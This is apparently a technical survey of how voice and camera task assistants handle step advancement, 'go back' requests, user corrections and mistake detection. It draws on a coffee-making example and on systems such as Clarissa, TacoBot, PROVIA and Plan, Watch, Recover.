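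Automatic advance leaves the user's hands and voice free, but the user has to deal with the assistant's errors. In the best-balanced result by Andrist and colleagues, the assistant would have advanced prematurely in 11% of sub-steps. With the ordinary penalty of 4 for a premature advance, the expected penalty is 0.44 per step, not counting any delay. If having to say "next" carries a penalty of 0.5, automatic advance and waiting for the user are about equal, and a small change in the assumed penalties would reverse their order. Before an irreversible step, where the penalty is 20, automatic advance would be clearly worse, with an expected penalty of 0.11 × 20 = 2.2.

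Wrong advances do less harm if the user can reverse them. After detecting the filter, the assistant could show "Filter in place. Next: rinse it" and let the user say "not yet". If this reduces the penalty for a wrong advance from 4 to 1, the expected penalty falls to 0.11. But if the user misses half of the wrong notices, the expected penalty is 0.11 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.28. A notice on a small display is easy to miss while pouring hot water, and a spoken one interrupts the user much as a question does. Saying "not yet" also can't reverse anything the user has already poured.

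Andrist and colleagues suggest combining these approaches. By default, the assistant would advance only when several signals agree, for example when the step looks complete, the user isn't speaking and about the expected time has passed. Otherwise it could ask "are you ready?" or wait. For pour-over coffee, it could advance and notify the user during filter preparation, ask whether the grounds are in before telling the user to wet them, and use a timer for the 30-second wait.

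There seems to be no controlled comparison of the three designs with people doing the same task. Andrist and colleagues used only recordings, and argue that current models make too many errors for a useful live study because users' frustration with the errors would obscure the effects of timing. This justifies delaying a trial of automatic advance with these models, but researchers could compare the designs without them. A hidden person could judge when each step is finished, and the software could add errors at a chosen rate. This would show how often users notice a wrong advance before acting on it, which is only assumed in the calculations above.

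## What should an assistant do when the user says "go back"?

An assistant that moves to the next step by itself is safer if the user can undo a wrong advance. This works only if the assistant changes the right part of the task state, but "go back", the natural thing to say, doesn't specify which part. The user may want to reread the previous instruction, report that they haven't done a step yet, cancel a command the assistant misheard, redo something they did badly, or leave the task and choose another.

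### Five meanings during one wait

Suppose the user wetted the grounds 17 seconds ago. The assistant counts steps 1–5 as complete, shows step 6 and has 13 seconds left on its timer when the user says "go back". In the row about a misheard "next", the assistant has already moved to step 7 by mistake.

| What the user means | Viewing position | Accepted progress | Record of actions | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
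| "Show me the last instruction again" | Step 5 | Still 1–5 | No change | Keeps running |
| "I never rinsed the filter" | Still step 6, with a note about the filter | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Withdraw the rinse, on the user's word | Keeps running |
| "I didn't say 'next'" | From step 7 back to step 6 | From 1–6 back to 1–5 | No change to the user's actions | Resumes with 13 seconds left |
| "I used too much water, so let me redo it" | First step of a new plan | Only what still holds, perhaps step 1 | Keep everything and add that the user gave up on this attempt | Stops |
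| "Let's make something else" | List of tasks | Save 1–5 | Save everything | Keeps running unless the user has given up on the coffee |

If the user only wants to reread the instruction, only the display should change. An assistant that stores a single step number would also treat step 5 as unfinished and tell the user to add the grounds again, and a user who followed that instruction might add a second dose.

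The missing rinse is harder to handle because the user mentions it only after adding the grounds. Unmarking step 4 leaves steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 complete, a combination that the task graph doesn't allow. Unmarking step 5 as well would be wrong, because the grounds are already in the dripper. Showing step 4 wouldn't help either, because rinsing the filter now would mean pouring water through the coffee. The assistant can only point out that it's too late to rinse this filter and ask whether to carry on. If the user had spoken up before adding the grounds, the assistant could have marked step 4 as incomplete and shown it.

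Suppose the user says "next week" to a friend and the assistant mishears it as the command "next". It marks step 6 complete and stops the timer with 18 seconds left. The user objects five seconds later. If the assistant restarts the timer at 18 seconds, the wait will be five seconds too long, because the water kept soaking in while the timer was stopped. The assistant can avoid this by storing the clock time at which the wait ends.

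The assistant shouldn't erase the user's progress when they leave the task. Someone who looks for a muffin recipe while waiting for their coffee probably still wants the coffee. But if they return the next morning, the saved progress is out of date because the water is cold and the grounds are stale.

### Clarissa on the Space Station

NASA researchers had to deal with misheard commands early, because their assistant, Clarissa, listened all the time. It read procedures aloud to astronauts on the International Space Station so that they could keep their eyes and hands on the work. According to *A Voice Enabled Procedure Browser for the International Space Station* (Rayner, Hockey and colleagues, 2005), the version installed in January 2005 covered five procedures, three for testing water and two for maintaining space suits. NASA tested it in orbit that June. Losing one's place is a nuisance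 because a typical station procedure has about 100 steps and 20 branch points.

Astronauts could move forward or back, or go to any step by number. *Talking through procedures*, by Aist, Dowding and colleagues, describes a prototype from December 2002 that had separate commands for "previous line" and "previous step". When a user says only "go back", it is unclear how far back they want to go, as well as what they mean.

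The astronauts asked for a way to hear a step before doing it. *A procedure assistant for astronauts in a functional programming architecture*, by Aist, Rayner and colleagues, describes the March 2003 version, in which a preview opened in a second window and began with the spoken words "Reading mode". Saying "Stop reading" returned the astronaut to normal execution. *Clarissa Spoken Dialogue System for Procedure Reading and Navigation*, by Hieronymus and Dowding, reports that the later Clarissa could also read ahead without losing its place and could answer the question "Where was I?". So it tracked the viewing position separately from the astronaut's place in the procedure. Astronauts could also start another procedure while the current one stayed in the background, which is the right way to handle a user who wants to leave a task and return to it.

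To correct Clarissa, an astronaut could say "undo" or "no, I said go to" followed by the step, according to Carey's *Clarissa Explains it All*. The software handled this by treating the whole state of the dialogue and the task as one object, with a pointer to the state before it. Each time the astronaut spoke, an update function took the old state and the command, and returned a new state and a list of things to do. It never altered the old state. Suppose Clarissa mishears "go to step 19" as "go to step 90":

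```
State A: at step 9
   heard "go to step 90"
State B: at step 90, previous state = A
   heard "I meant step 19"
State C: computed from A, at step 19
```

For a plain "undo", Clarissa follows the pointer from B to A. For a correction, it then applies the new command to A, so nothing from the wrong turn remains. *Side effect free dialogue management in a voice enabled procedure browser* (Rayner and Hockey, 2004) presents this as a general design. "Side-effect free" means that working out the new state changes nothing else. The design's important addition to earlier ones was to put information about the task into the same state as information about the conversation. Rayner and Hockey report that this simplifies corrections, confirmations and regression testing, in which developers rerun old examples to check that new code hasn't broken anything.

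Restoring a state doesn't take a picture off the screen, though, so the 2003 version also computed an inverse for each output. To make a correction, it restored the state and ran the inverses. Some outputs have no useful inverse, such as a wrong instruction that Clarissa has already read out to the astronaut.

Clarissa had an optional "Challenge Verify Mode" for crucial steps, in which it wouldn't continue until the astronaut said the step was complete. Clarissa had no camera, so the check relied on the astronaut's answer being correct.

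Clarissa also had to work out which speech was meant for it, since astronauts talk to each other and to mission control. Rayner and colleagues gave each kind of error a cost:

| Error | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a command that it had understood correctly | 1 |
| Acting on a command that it had misunderstood | 2 |
| Acting on speech that wasn't meant for it | 3 |

They reasoned that a wrong action is considerably harder to correct than a missed command, which the astronaut can just repeat. Acting on speech meant for someone else is even worse, presumably because the astronaut isn't expecting anything to happen and may not notice that the procedure has moved to another step.

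On 10,409 recorded utterances, a simple confidence threshold ignored 7.1% of correctly understood commands and accepted 8.9% of speech that wasn't meant for Clarissa. A trained classifier that also used the recognised words cut these rates to 4.3% and 4.7%. It still accepted 28.1% of the commands that Clarissa had misunderstood, down from 48.7%, which is a good reason to have an undo command. Rayner and colleagues don't report how often a correction left the astronaut in the right place in the procedure.

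### Undoing the dialogue and undoing the work

Clarissa's design can restore any earlier state of the assistant. It can't dry the coffee grounds. The user who used too much water and says "go back" wants an earlier state of the dripper, and the closest the assistant can get is a new plan:

1. Throw away the filter and the wet grounds.
2. Check that there is enough hot water, and boil more if not.
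3. Grind more beans.
4. Fit and rinse a new filter.
5. Add the new grounds and wet them with less water.

The first item isn't one of the original seven steps, so going back through the recipe wouldn't produce it. The plan also depends on what ingredients are left. If the user has no more beans, the assistant should probably suggest carrying on and accepting a worse cup. An assistant that notices a mistake before the user does needs the same kind of plan.

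Much of the rich undo mechanism in COLLAGEN, a 1990s toolkit for building software agents that work alongside a user, depends on a world that the software can reset. Rich and Sidner (1996), in *Segmented Interaction History in a Collaborative Agent*, tested it on planning air travel. COLLAGEN grouped the interaction history into segments, each with a purpose such as "specify airlines", and the user could pick a segment and ask to return to it. Their later paper, *COLLAGEN* (1998), defines five operations by what they do to the state of the conversation and the state of the application, here the travel planner.

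| Operation | What it does in the travel planner | What it would need in the coffee task |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Drops the current goal and leaves the application alone | Nothing |
| Retry | Resets the application to the start of a segment, to try another way | Dry grounds |
| Revisit | Resets it to the end of a segment, to pick up from there | The dripper as it was then |
| Undo | Resets it as if the user had never started the segment | Dry grounds |
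| Replay | Repeats the segment's actions in the present situation | Fresh beans and a new filter |

Rich and Sidner explicitly assume that the application provides some way to re-establish any earlier state. This is possible in a flight search but not in a kitchen, where the assistant can apply retry, revisit and undo only to its own records. Replay comes closest to redoing a step, and it allows for old actions that no longer make sense, such as adding an airline that is already on the list. In a kitchen, the user would have to carry out the replayed actions, and the assistant would have to find out which ones still apply.

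TacoBot, Ohio State University's TaskBot, had a simpler mechanism. It kept a stack of previous dialogue states, with the latest on top, so that users could return to them. It also recognised requests to go back several steps or to a particular step, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System*. The stack suits a user who wants to read an instruction again, but it doesn't record whether the user has done the step. Before starting a task, users could go back and choose another. Once they had started, the competition's rules didn't let them return to the search, even if that was what they meant by "go back".

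TacoBot's speech recogniser also often turned "step four" into "step for", and the team fixed common errors like this with a list of replacements. When a request didn't fit the current state, TacoBot kept the state unchanged and offered help, which is a simple safeguard worth copying.

Adding a camera causes a problem for both designs. Suppose the assistant wrongly hears "next" 12 seconds into the wait, the camera detects the user adding a little more water at 15 seconds, and the user says "undo" at 17. Restoring the state from 12 seconds removes the false "next", but it also erases the record of the extra water, which is still in the dripper. Clarissa didn't have this problem because it tracked only spoken commands. An assistant with sensors should instead keep a log of events and recompute the state without the misheard command. User interface researchers call removing one action from the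 middle of a history selective undo, and *Communication, Action and History* mentions formal treatments of it.

### Repair after a misunderstanding

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, use the term "repair" for how people recover from such misunderstandings. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) summarises their finding that people tend to correct their own words instead of having someone else do it, and tend to do so early.

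A speaker often can't tell that the listener has misunderstood until the listener responds. In 1992, the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff described the correction that follows as third-position repair. In the coffee task, the user might say "go back", meaning that they want to redo the step. The assistant replies "Step 5 again: add the grounds", which shows that it has understood something else, so the user can say "no, I mean I used too much water". *Repairs in a Block World* (2024), which tests whether models that handle images and text can follow such corrections, points out that they usually call for a very specific revision of what the listener has already understood. Here the assistant should change its reading of "go back" and keep everything else it knows about the coffee.

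This sequence works only if the assistant's response shows how it understood the request. If it silently removes step 5 from the completed steps, the user can't catch a misunderstanding until the assistant asks for more grounds. Saying "Showing step 5 again, timer still running" takes two seconds and tells the user that the assistant is repeating the instruction without undoing the step. On a display, the assistant could show a list of completed steps next to the instruction.

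The right response also depends on how far the misunderstanding has gone. Buß and Schlangen (2011), in *DIUM*, distinguish revisions that a dialogue system makes before it has visibly reacted, which are just internal bookkeeping, from revisions it makes afterwards. A physical task adds a third case, in which the user has already acted on the wrong instruction. If the assistant misheard "next" and has only changed the display, it can change it back. If it has also said "pour the rest", it should tell the user to ignore that instruction. If the user has already poured, the wait is over, regardless of which step the task state records.

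### Working out which meaning is right

The user's wording often shows what they mean. "No, I said" suggests that the assistant misheard a command, "read that again" concerns only the display, and "I haven't" concerns progress. One utterance can also have two meanings, so TacoBot's classifier can assign several labels at once. Chen and colleagues give the example "No, I want to know how to wash my car", which both rejects TacoBot's last response and requests a new task.

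When the wording is ambiguous, timing helps show what the user means. A user who says "go back" one second after the display changes is probably objecting to the change. After 17 seconds of quiet waiting, they are more likely to be talking about the instruction or the coffee. The camera can help too. A user who is looking at the display with idle hands probably wants to read something, whereas one who is holding the dripper over the bin probably wants to start again. If the grounds are visibly wet, the user is unlikely to mean that they haven't added them yet.

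The assistant doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity. If the user says "go back" just after step 4, the rinse, they may want to reread the instructions or may not have done the step. In both cases, the assistant should show step 4. It can also lower its confidence that the filter is wet and use the camera to check.

It should ask when the likely meanings lead to different actions and one of them would be costly if wrong. Let q be the probability that the user wants to redo the coffee, with reading the instruction again as the only alternative. Showing the instruction to someone who wants a redo carries a penalty of 1, because they have to explain themselves. Telling someone to throw away good coffee carries a penalty of 20, and a question costs 0.5, as before:

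showing the instruction = q

starting the redo = 20 × (1 − q)

asking = 0.5

The assistant should show the instruction if q is below 0.5 and start the redo only if q is above 0.975. In between, it should ask something like "Read step 5 again, or start the coffee over?" The range for asking is wide and doesn't depend much on the exact penalties. Reducing the larger penalty from 20 to 10 only lowers the upper limit to 0.95.

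### When the user and the sensors disagree

Some corrections are about what the user wants, such as which instruction to show or whether to make coffee. The assistant should comply with these, because no sensor provides better evidence of what the user wants than the user does. Corrections about what has happened are different, because the user can be wrong.

Suppose the camera gives a probability of 0.95 that the grounds are in the dripper, and the user says "I haven't added them yet". If people who haven't added the grounds are 50 times as likely to say this as people who have, the odds that the grounds are missing rise from 1:19 to 50:19, or a probability of 0.72. The user is probably right, even though the camera reading was fairly strong. But if the view is so clear that the camera gives 0.999, the same statement raises the probability that the grounds are missing only to about 0.05,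 and the assistant has probably misheard the user or misunderstood which grounds they mean.

The risk of believing the user also depends on whether they say a step is done or not done. Wrongly believing that a step isn't done will usually lead the assistant to give an unnecessary instruction, while wrongly believing that it is done may lead the assistant to send the user on to a step they can't undo. The assistant should therefore accept "not yet" readily, but check "done" more carefully when the camera view suggests otherwise and the next step is irreversible.

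An assistant that always deferred to the user would lose much of the benefit of having sensors. Grosz's apprentice, for example, typed "OK" before finding both screws. The assistant also receives only the speech recogniser's transcript of what the user said, and losing the "n't" from "I haven't" reverses the meaning.

Never deferring is worse, because a user who can see the dripper will soon stop trusting an assistant that argues about it. As a compromise, the assistant can reasonably mention the conflict once, for example "I can't see any grounds in the filter. Are they in?" If the user confirms, it should continue and record that step 5 is complete on the user's word. ProcAgent instead lets the user carry on but keeps the old state. That avoids recording something false, but if the user was right, the same conflict is likely to come up again at the next step.

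### How well voice models handle corrections

All of this assumes that the assistant understands the correction and acts on it. Tests from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that voice models often don't, although none of these tests involves a physical task.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) recorded people having unscripted conversations with voice models. In its Voice Editing category, speakers change their minds mid-sentence or revise something from an earlier turn, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six". The last request usually calls for a summary or revision that includes all the changes, and the model has to get every detail right. Models passed 17.99% of these conversations on average, the lowest score of the four categories. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 49.57%.

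Corrections fail less often in everyday use than these rates suggest, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which contributors kept talking until one of two models made a mistake. However, Gosai and colleagues used teacher forcing and scored only the last reply, which probably makes the test easier.

Newer models do better. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led the benchmark's ranking for spoken output with 48.45% across all four categories, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. An earlier GPT Realtime model had scored 20.35%. GPT-Realtime-2 was tested on the highest of its five reasoning settings, but the default is "low", to keep delays short, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*. An assistant guiding someone through a physical task in real time would probably have to use one of the faster settings.

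Users also correct an assistant while it is still talking. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this, using 200 conversations in which a synthetic user interrupts with new information. It sorts the failures into three main types. A model may ignore the new information, sometimes after acknowledging it. For example, one model accepted a request to avoid caffeine and then recommended a caffeinated drink. A model may also forget something the user asked for earlier, or answer only the interruption and drop the original request.

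| Model | Ignored the update | Forgot an earlier request | Dropped the original task | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 42 | 39 | 16 | 48.5% |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 29 | 45 | 35 | 45.0% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 73 | 53 | 16 | 26.5% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 38 | 65 | 64 | 16.5% |

In the coffee task, a model that forgets an earlier request might handle "go back" properly but lose track of the user's smaller cup.

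To measure the effect of the interruption itself, Modi and colleagues reran 48 of the conversations, supplying the same information after the model had finished speaking. Failures fell 40%, from 92 to 55. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the benchmark includes only conversations on which a model had already failed, and a second attempt at such tasks tends to go better. Even if none of the drop was due to chance, most of the failures were not caused by the interruption.

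*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests voice models that carry out requests by calling software tools, which is how an assistant would change its task state or set a timer. The models handled "um" and hesitation reasonably well, but did worse when users corrected themselves mid-request. GPT-Realtime succeeded in 58.8% of those cases, Gemini Live 2.5 in 47.1%, and a system that chained a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser in 17.6%. These scores are all multiples of 1/17, so there were probably only 17 such cases, and the top two models would differ by only two.

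The benchmark's explanation is that models commit to a value before the correction arrives, and that they need to distinguish provisional values from confirmed ones. For "go back to step three, no, four", the assistant should treat "three" as provisional until the user has finished speaking. It also has to distinguish a correction from a new request. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) recommends giving each tool call a field that marks this difference, with the example of a user changing a bank transfer from 50 euros to 40. Without such a field, a user who says "set a timer for 30 seconds" and then "no, 40" could end up with two timers, and the unwanted 30-second one would ring first.

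## What should happen to the plan when the user makes a mistake or changes the order?

Unless the user says something like "go back", the assistant has to judge from the work itself whether something is wrong. An action the plan doesn't call for at that point may be a mistake, but it may also be harmless or correct an earlier mistake. The assistant has to decide whether to accept the action, flag it or change the remaining steps.

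### Five kinds of deviation

| Deviation | Coffee example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change of order | The user grinds the beans after rinsing the filter | Accept it silently and mark step 2 complete |
| Skipped step | The user reaches for the grounds while the filter is still dry | Flag it before the grounds go in; after that, plan around the missing rinse |
| Wrong execution | The user tips whole beans into the filter | Flag it before the water goes in, and keep step 5 open |
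| Substitution | The user fits a metal filter instead of a paper one | Accept it and drop the rinse, which is there to remove the taste of paper |
| Repair | The user tips the beans back out and grinds them | Stay silent, and mark step 5 complete once the grounds are in |

In the task graph, the user can grind the coffee late but must rinse the filter before adding the grounds. If they add grounds to a dry filter, the warning should be about the missed rinse. Ozsoy and colleagues take this approach in their prompt, which tells the model to list the missing prerequisite instead of marking a step wrong just because it came too early.

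It's hard to be sure that the user has skipped a step, because they may still do it later. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) therefore treats every omission as provisional until the video ends. That makes sense for scoring, but it's too late for a warning to help the user. A live assistant can often be sure sooner. When the user is making coffee, for example, they can do the rinse late, but only until the grounds go in. The best time for a warning is therefore just before the user does something that makes the missing step impossible.

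Feldman and colleagues also divide wrong executions into modifications and slips, based on their consequences. A modification, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon, departs from the instruction but may not affect the result. A slip, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl, fails to achieve the step's goal and needs a repair. An assistant should flag every slip, but it should flag a modification only if it affects the result.

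Test data often define mistakes differently. The main score used by Feldman and colleagues counts modifications and even repairs as errors. Ozsoy and colleagues describe a video in which someone pours water into a cup and then into the bowl. The annotators marked both pours as mistakes, while the model treated them as one correct step. An assistant trained to match such labels could interrupt people who have just corrected a mistake.

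### Earlier mistake detectors

An online detector has to find mistakes using only the video so far. PREGO, from 2024, recognises the current step and has a language model predict from the earlier steps what it should be. If the two differ, it reports a mistake. Seminara and colleagues' task-graph method, from the same year, looks for missing prerequisites instead.

Both methods can miss that the user added whole beans instead of grounds. If the recogniser labels the action as "add the grounds", the action matches the step PREGO predicted, and all its prerequisites in the graph are complete. MistSense, from 2025, can detect badly executed steps, but it needs labelled recordings of mistakes and data on the position of the user's hands.

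*ESTANet* (Lee, Ghoddoosian and colleagues, 2026) detects mistakes after training only on recordings of the task done correctly. It runs four small step recognisers side by side. Two are trained on short stretches of video and two on longer ones, and one recogniser in each group has an extra component that makes it react more strongly to unfamiliar input. The four outputs mostly match while the user works correctly and tend to diverge when something unusual happens. The system makes four pairwise comparisons between the recognisers and reports a mistake when the outputs differ in at least three.

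The F1 scores below are for the EgoPER cooking videos. A detection counts only if it overlaps the true segment by at least half. The speeds include the time needed to process the video.

| Detector | Sign of a mistake | F1 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREGO | The step differs from the predicted one | 0.122 | 1.33 |
| Task graph | A prerequisite is missing | 0.209 | 37.0 |
| MistSense | The video resembles labelled mistakes | Not tested | 2.5 |
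| ESTANet | The recognisers disagree | 0.216 | 24.4 |

ESTANet only slightly outperforms the task graph. Its F1 rises to 0.472 when a detection needs only a 10% overlap to count as correct, which means many of its detections are in roughly the right place but have the wrong start or end. It can miss even obvious mistakes at the beginning of a task, when it has no earlier steps to compare with. And because a disagreement between recognisers doesn't show what the mistake was, the assistant would have little to base a repair on.

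PREGO and the task-graph method can also misjudge the steps that follow a mistake. Wen and colleagues point out that both add recognised steps to their history, including mistakes, and judge the next step against it. If the user puts whole beans in the filter instead of ground coffee, the history shows that the coffee is in, so pouring the water looks correct.

### How PROVIA separates actions from progress

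PROVIA, which Wen and colleagues published in September 2026, separates what the user did from what counts as progress. Before the task starts, it learns an automaton, a finite-state machine with a probability for each next step, from recordings of people doing the task correctly. It arranges the recorded sequences as a tree that branches wherever they differ, then merges two points in the tree if the same steps appear to follow both. In the coffee task, "boil, then grind" and "grind, then boil" should lead to the same state.

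While the user works, PROVIA repeats four operations:

1. A network estimates eight times a second whether the current step has just ended. When the accumulated probability reaches one half, PROVIA closes the step and opens the next one.
2. PROVIA updates a belief about the user's position in the automaton and about whether the step was correct, a mistake or a repair. Only the part of the belief in which the step was correct moves forward.
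3. It adds the step to the record of actions, whether or not the user did it correctly. This record is a learned summary in the form of numbers, so an assistant couldn't read it out to the user.
4. It checks whether the evidence of a mistake is strong enough for an alarm.

Suppose PROVIA gives a probability of 1 that the user has completed steps 1–4. The user then tips something into the filter, and PROVIA gives a probability of 0.3 that the user did this correctly and 0.7 that it was a mistake. The probability that step 5 is complete is then 0.3, and the probability that the user has still completed only steps 1–4 is 0.7. The record of actions includes the event either way.

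A repair doesn't advance PROVIA's belief about the current step either. This works if the user tips out the beans and then adds proper grounds, because adding the grounds counts as a separate correct step. It works less well when the repair also completes the step, such as when someone moves water from the wrong bowl to the right one. PROVIA can then catch up only because it allows for steps it failed to detect. An assistant that gives instructions should mark such a step complete as soon as the repair succeeds, or it will tell the user to move the water again.

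The alarm rule combines evidence from successive steps:

evidence = (odds of a mistake after seeing the step) / (odds before seeing it)

new total = (1 + old total) × evidence

Suppose the probability of a mistake in step 5 rises from 0.2 beforehand to 0.5 afterwards. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so the evidence is 4, and the total goes from zero to (1 + 0) × 4 = 4. If the next step doubles the odds, the total becomes (1 + 4) × 2 = 10. If the next step instead looks fine and cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value, the total falls to (1 + 4) × 0.25 = 1.25. PROVIA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, then resets the total but keeps the belief and the record of actions. Two weak signs can therefore trigger an alarm together, but the alarm comes one step after the mistake that caused the first sign.

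Wen and colleagues set a limit on false alarms, such as 0.1 per minute of correct work. They choose the threshold that catches the most mistakes within this limit on one set of recordings, then test it on another.

### What PROVIA catches

The researchers compared PROVIA with other detectors and with three simple rules that ignore the video. The rules score a step by its position in the sequence, the time elapsed, or how often people in the training recordings made a mistake at that position. Each cell gives the share of mistakes PROVIA caught, then the share caught by the best of the three rules.

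| Recordings | 0.1 false alarms a minute | 0.5 a minute | 1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D (cooking) | 0.154 / 0.102 | 0.600 / 0.532 | 0.839 / 0.826 |
| HoloAssist (mixed tasks) | 0.034 / 0.018 | 0.124 / 0.058 | 0.210 / 0.139 |
| IndustReal (toy car) | 0.098 / 0.294 | 0.392 / 0.588 | 0.667 / 0.882 |

At the strictest budget, PROVIA caught about 68 of the 442 mistakes in the cooking videos (a recall of about 0.15). When the researchers cleared the record of actions before every step, it caught about 50 (a recall of 0.112). The best competing detector had a recall of 0.128. These figures are slightly inflated because an alarm can also count as catching a mistake in the previous step. Without that allowance, PROVIA's recall is 0.094.

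If making the coffee takes four minutes, a budget of 0.1 false alarms a minute would mean one false alarm every two or three brews. Many users would accept that, but they would get little help. At one false alarm a minute, PROVIA catches most of the cooking mistakes, but it would raise about four false alarms per brew. The rule based on step position does almost as well without any visual input.

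On the toy car, PROVIA did worse than all three rules at every budget, and no other detector beat all three. The test set has only 17 mistakes, and the thresholds depended on four, so we can't conclude much about the method from this result. Still, these recordings provide no evidence that the detectors' alarms are better than guesses based on timing.

Some alarms would also come too late. With a budget of 0.5, 82% of PROVIA's detections in the cooking videos came before the next step, but the median delay was 9.3 seconds after the mistake ended. Someone holding a full kettle could pour water over the unground beans in that time.

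The weakest part of the system is its automata, which are nearly linear and rarely allow more than one next step. Merging shrank the original trees by only 1–14%. One reason is the lack of data. CaptainCook4D has an average of 3.9 entirely correct training recordings per recipe. The seven coffee steps can be done in eight correct orders, so four recordings could show at most half of them.

When a user changes the order harmlessly, PROVIA can become more likely to infer a mistake. With four correct recordings, it gives a total probability of 0.5 / (4 + 1) = 0.1 to a next step that none of them contains, and such a step doesn't advance accepted progress. For a short task such as making coffee, a task graph that someone has checked by hand is better, because it accepts all eight orders from the start.

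### Comparing the video with the instructions

PROVIA learns what is correct from recordings, without using the written recipe. Feldman and colleagues instead give a vision-language model the written instructions, the video since the last detected action and up to 12 of its earlier conclusions. The model examines five seconds of video, then ten, then 15, and so on until it detects that an action has ended. It then identifies the step, when it started and ended, and whether the user did it correctly, and explains any mistake.

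The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on EgoPER recordings with and without mistakes. Its F1, averaged over correct and mistaken actions, was 0.841 on 58 test videos. A version that split the work between three separately trained components scored 0.807, partly because errors in identifying the step carried over into later judgements.

| Deviation | Examples in the test | Share detected | F1 |
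|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 33 | 84.8% | 0.862 |
| Slip | 19 | 57.9% | 0.564 |
| Unnecessary extra action | 16 | 81.3% | 0.722 |
| Repair | 5 | 60.0% | 0.400 |

The trained model is best at detecting modifications, many of which a user could safely ignore. Slips always need a repair, but the model misses eight of the 19. Its list of omitted steps overlapped the true list by 95.4%, but it produced that list only at the end.

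Without the extra training, the same model had an F1 of 0.089. This is an average of two scores, so neither can have been above 0.178, and the model did badly even on correct actions. It must have failed largely at finding where actions start and end, not just at judging them. It also reported many completed steps as missing, which fits this explanation.

Ozsoy and colleagues had much better results without task-specific training, but their largest model has 397 billion parameters and processes the whole video before answering. In a coffee video, it detected that someone had spilled many of the beans on the table while pouring them into the grinder. It was worse at detecting omissions. On the coffee recipe, it found 52.6% of the skipped steps, but its list of missing steps overlapped the true list by only 10.5%, so most of the omissions it reported were wrong. A live assistant with that error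 rate would keep prompting users to do things they had already done.

Training greatly improved the model in Feldman and colleagues' study, but the training and test videos show the same five recipes. To get similar results for another task, a developer would probably need recordings of people getting that task wrong. On the 25 test videos that contain mistakes, ESTANet scored 0.270 and the trained model scored 0.862. But ESTANet is far smaller and had learned only from videos without mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reading the instructions.

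### Plan, Watch, Recover

When the user makes a mistake, the system needs to detect it and also tell the user how to continue. *Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Meta that divides this work between two models. A fast model receives video at two frames per second and repeatedly decides whether to stay silent or interrupt the user. A slower planner maintains a written plan in which each step is completed, current or next. It also describes what the camera should show during the current step and once that step is finished.

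The planner runs only when the fast model interrupts. If the user has finished a step, the planner moves on to the next one and writes new visual cues. If the user has deviated, it adds a recovery step. After the user tips in whole beans, the revised plan might look like this:

```
Completed:  boil water, place filter, rinse filter
Current:    tip the beans out and grind them (recovery)
            in progress: whole beans visible, or grinder running
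            finished: grinder stopped, grounds ready to use
Next:       add the grounds, wet and wait, pour the rest
```

The rinse is still complete because tipping out dry beans doesn't undo it. The fast model writes its warning before the planner runs, so the new plan affects only later messages.

The fast model receives up to 15 eight-second video clips, one of the latest moments and the others from earlier times when the plan changed. The planner receives only the latest clip and relies on the old plan for everything before it. This saves computing time, but the planner can't easily recover anything missing from the old plan.

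To test the system, Kundu and colleagues collected EgoProactive, 700 videos from people wearing smart glasses. Participants followed scripts for tasks such as cooking and household repairs. Some scripts had them skip a step, change the order or use the wrong tool, and then fix the mistake. Others included distractions, such as eating crackers while a pan heated. The count of test instances with deviations is 1,833 in the paper's introduction but 3,433 in its results, where it includes moments when the assistant should stay silent.

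Pro2Bench combines EgoProactive with five existing video collections, annotated in the same format. Only EgoProactive includes labelled deviations. The researchers trained their models on four of the other collections and kept EgoProactive for testing, so the fast model had no training on those deviations. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the recovery advice from 1 to 5, but only for deviations that the system had detected.

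| System | Plan | Deviations detected | Recovery advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, Watch, Recover (Llama 4) | Its own | 78.7% | 2.72 |
| Plan, Watch, Recover (Llama 4) | Reference plan supplied | 99.6% | 4.82 |
| One trained Llama 4 model | None | 68.1% | 1.72 |
| Untrained Llama 4 | Its own | 38.6% | 4.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 72.1% | 2.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its own | 28.4% | 2.65 |

Giving an untrained model a plan made it miss more deviations. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the plan makes the model more likely to stay silent because it keeps repeating which step the user is "currently" on. However, a model without a plan can detect many deviations simply by interrupting constantly. GPT-5.2 detected 99.2% of the deviations without a plan, but it almost never stayed silent when it should have.

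The reference plan behind the 99.6% includes the scripted mistakes, so the figure doesn't prove that a good plan solves the problem. In a session about adjusting a skateboard, one step of the plan is to pick up a household wrench instead of a skate tool, and the next is to overtighten a nut. The reference answers and the trained system's messages include both steps as instructions to the user. An assistant that warned the user against the wrong wrench would lose marks. The test therefore partly measures whether the system can repeat the script, and the result doesn't show how well it would detect mistakes with an ordinary set of correct instructions.

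The result with the system's own plan is more informative, because the planner doesn't receive the script. With that plan, the system detects about four in five deviations, but its advice scores well below untrained Llama 4's. The faulty reference answers may explain some of this gap, since sensible advice can differ from them. The benefit of the reference plan also depends on the model. When the researchers built the system on Qwen3.6 instead, the reference plan lowered detection from 64.9% to 54.5%.

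### When a missed mistake freezes the plan

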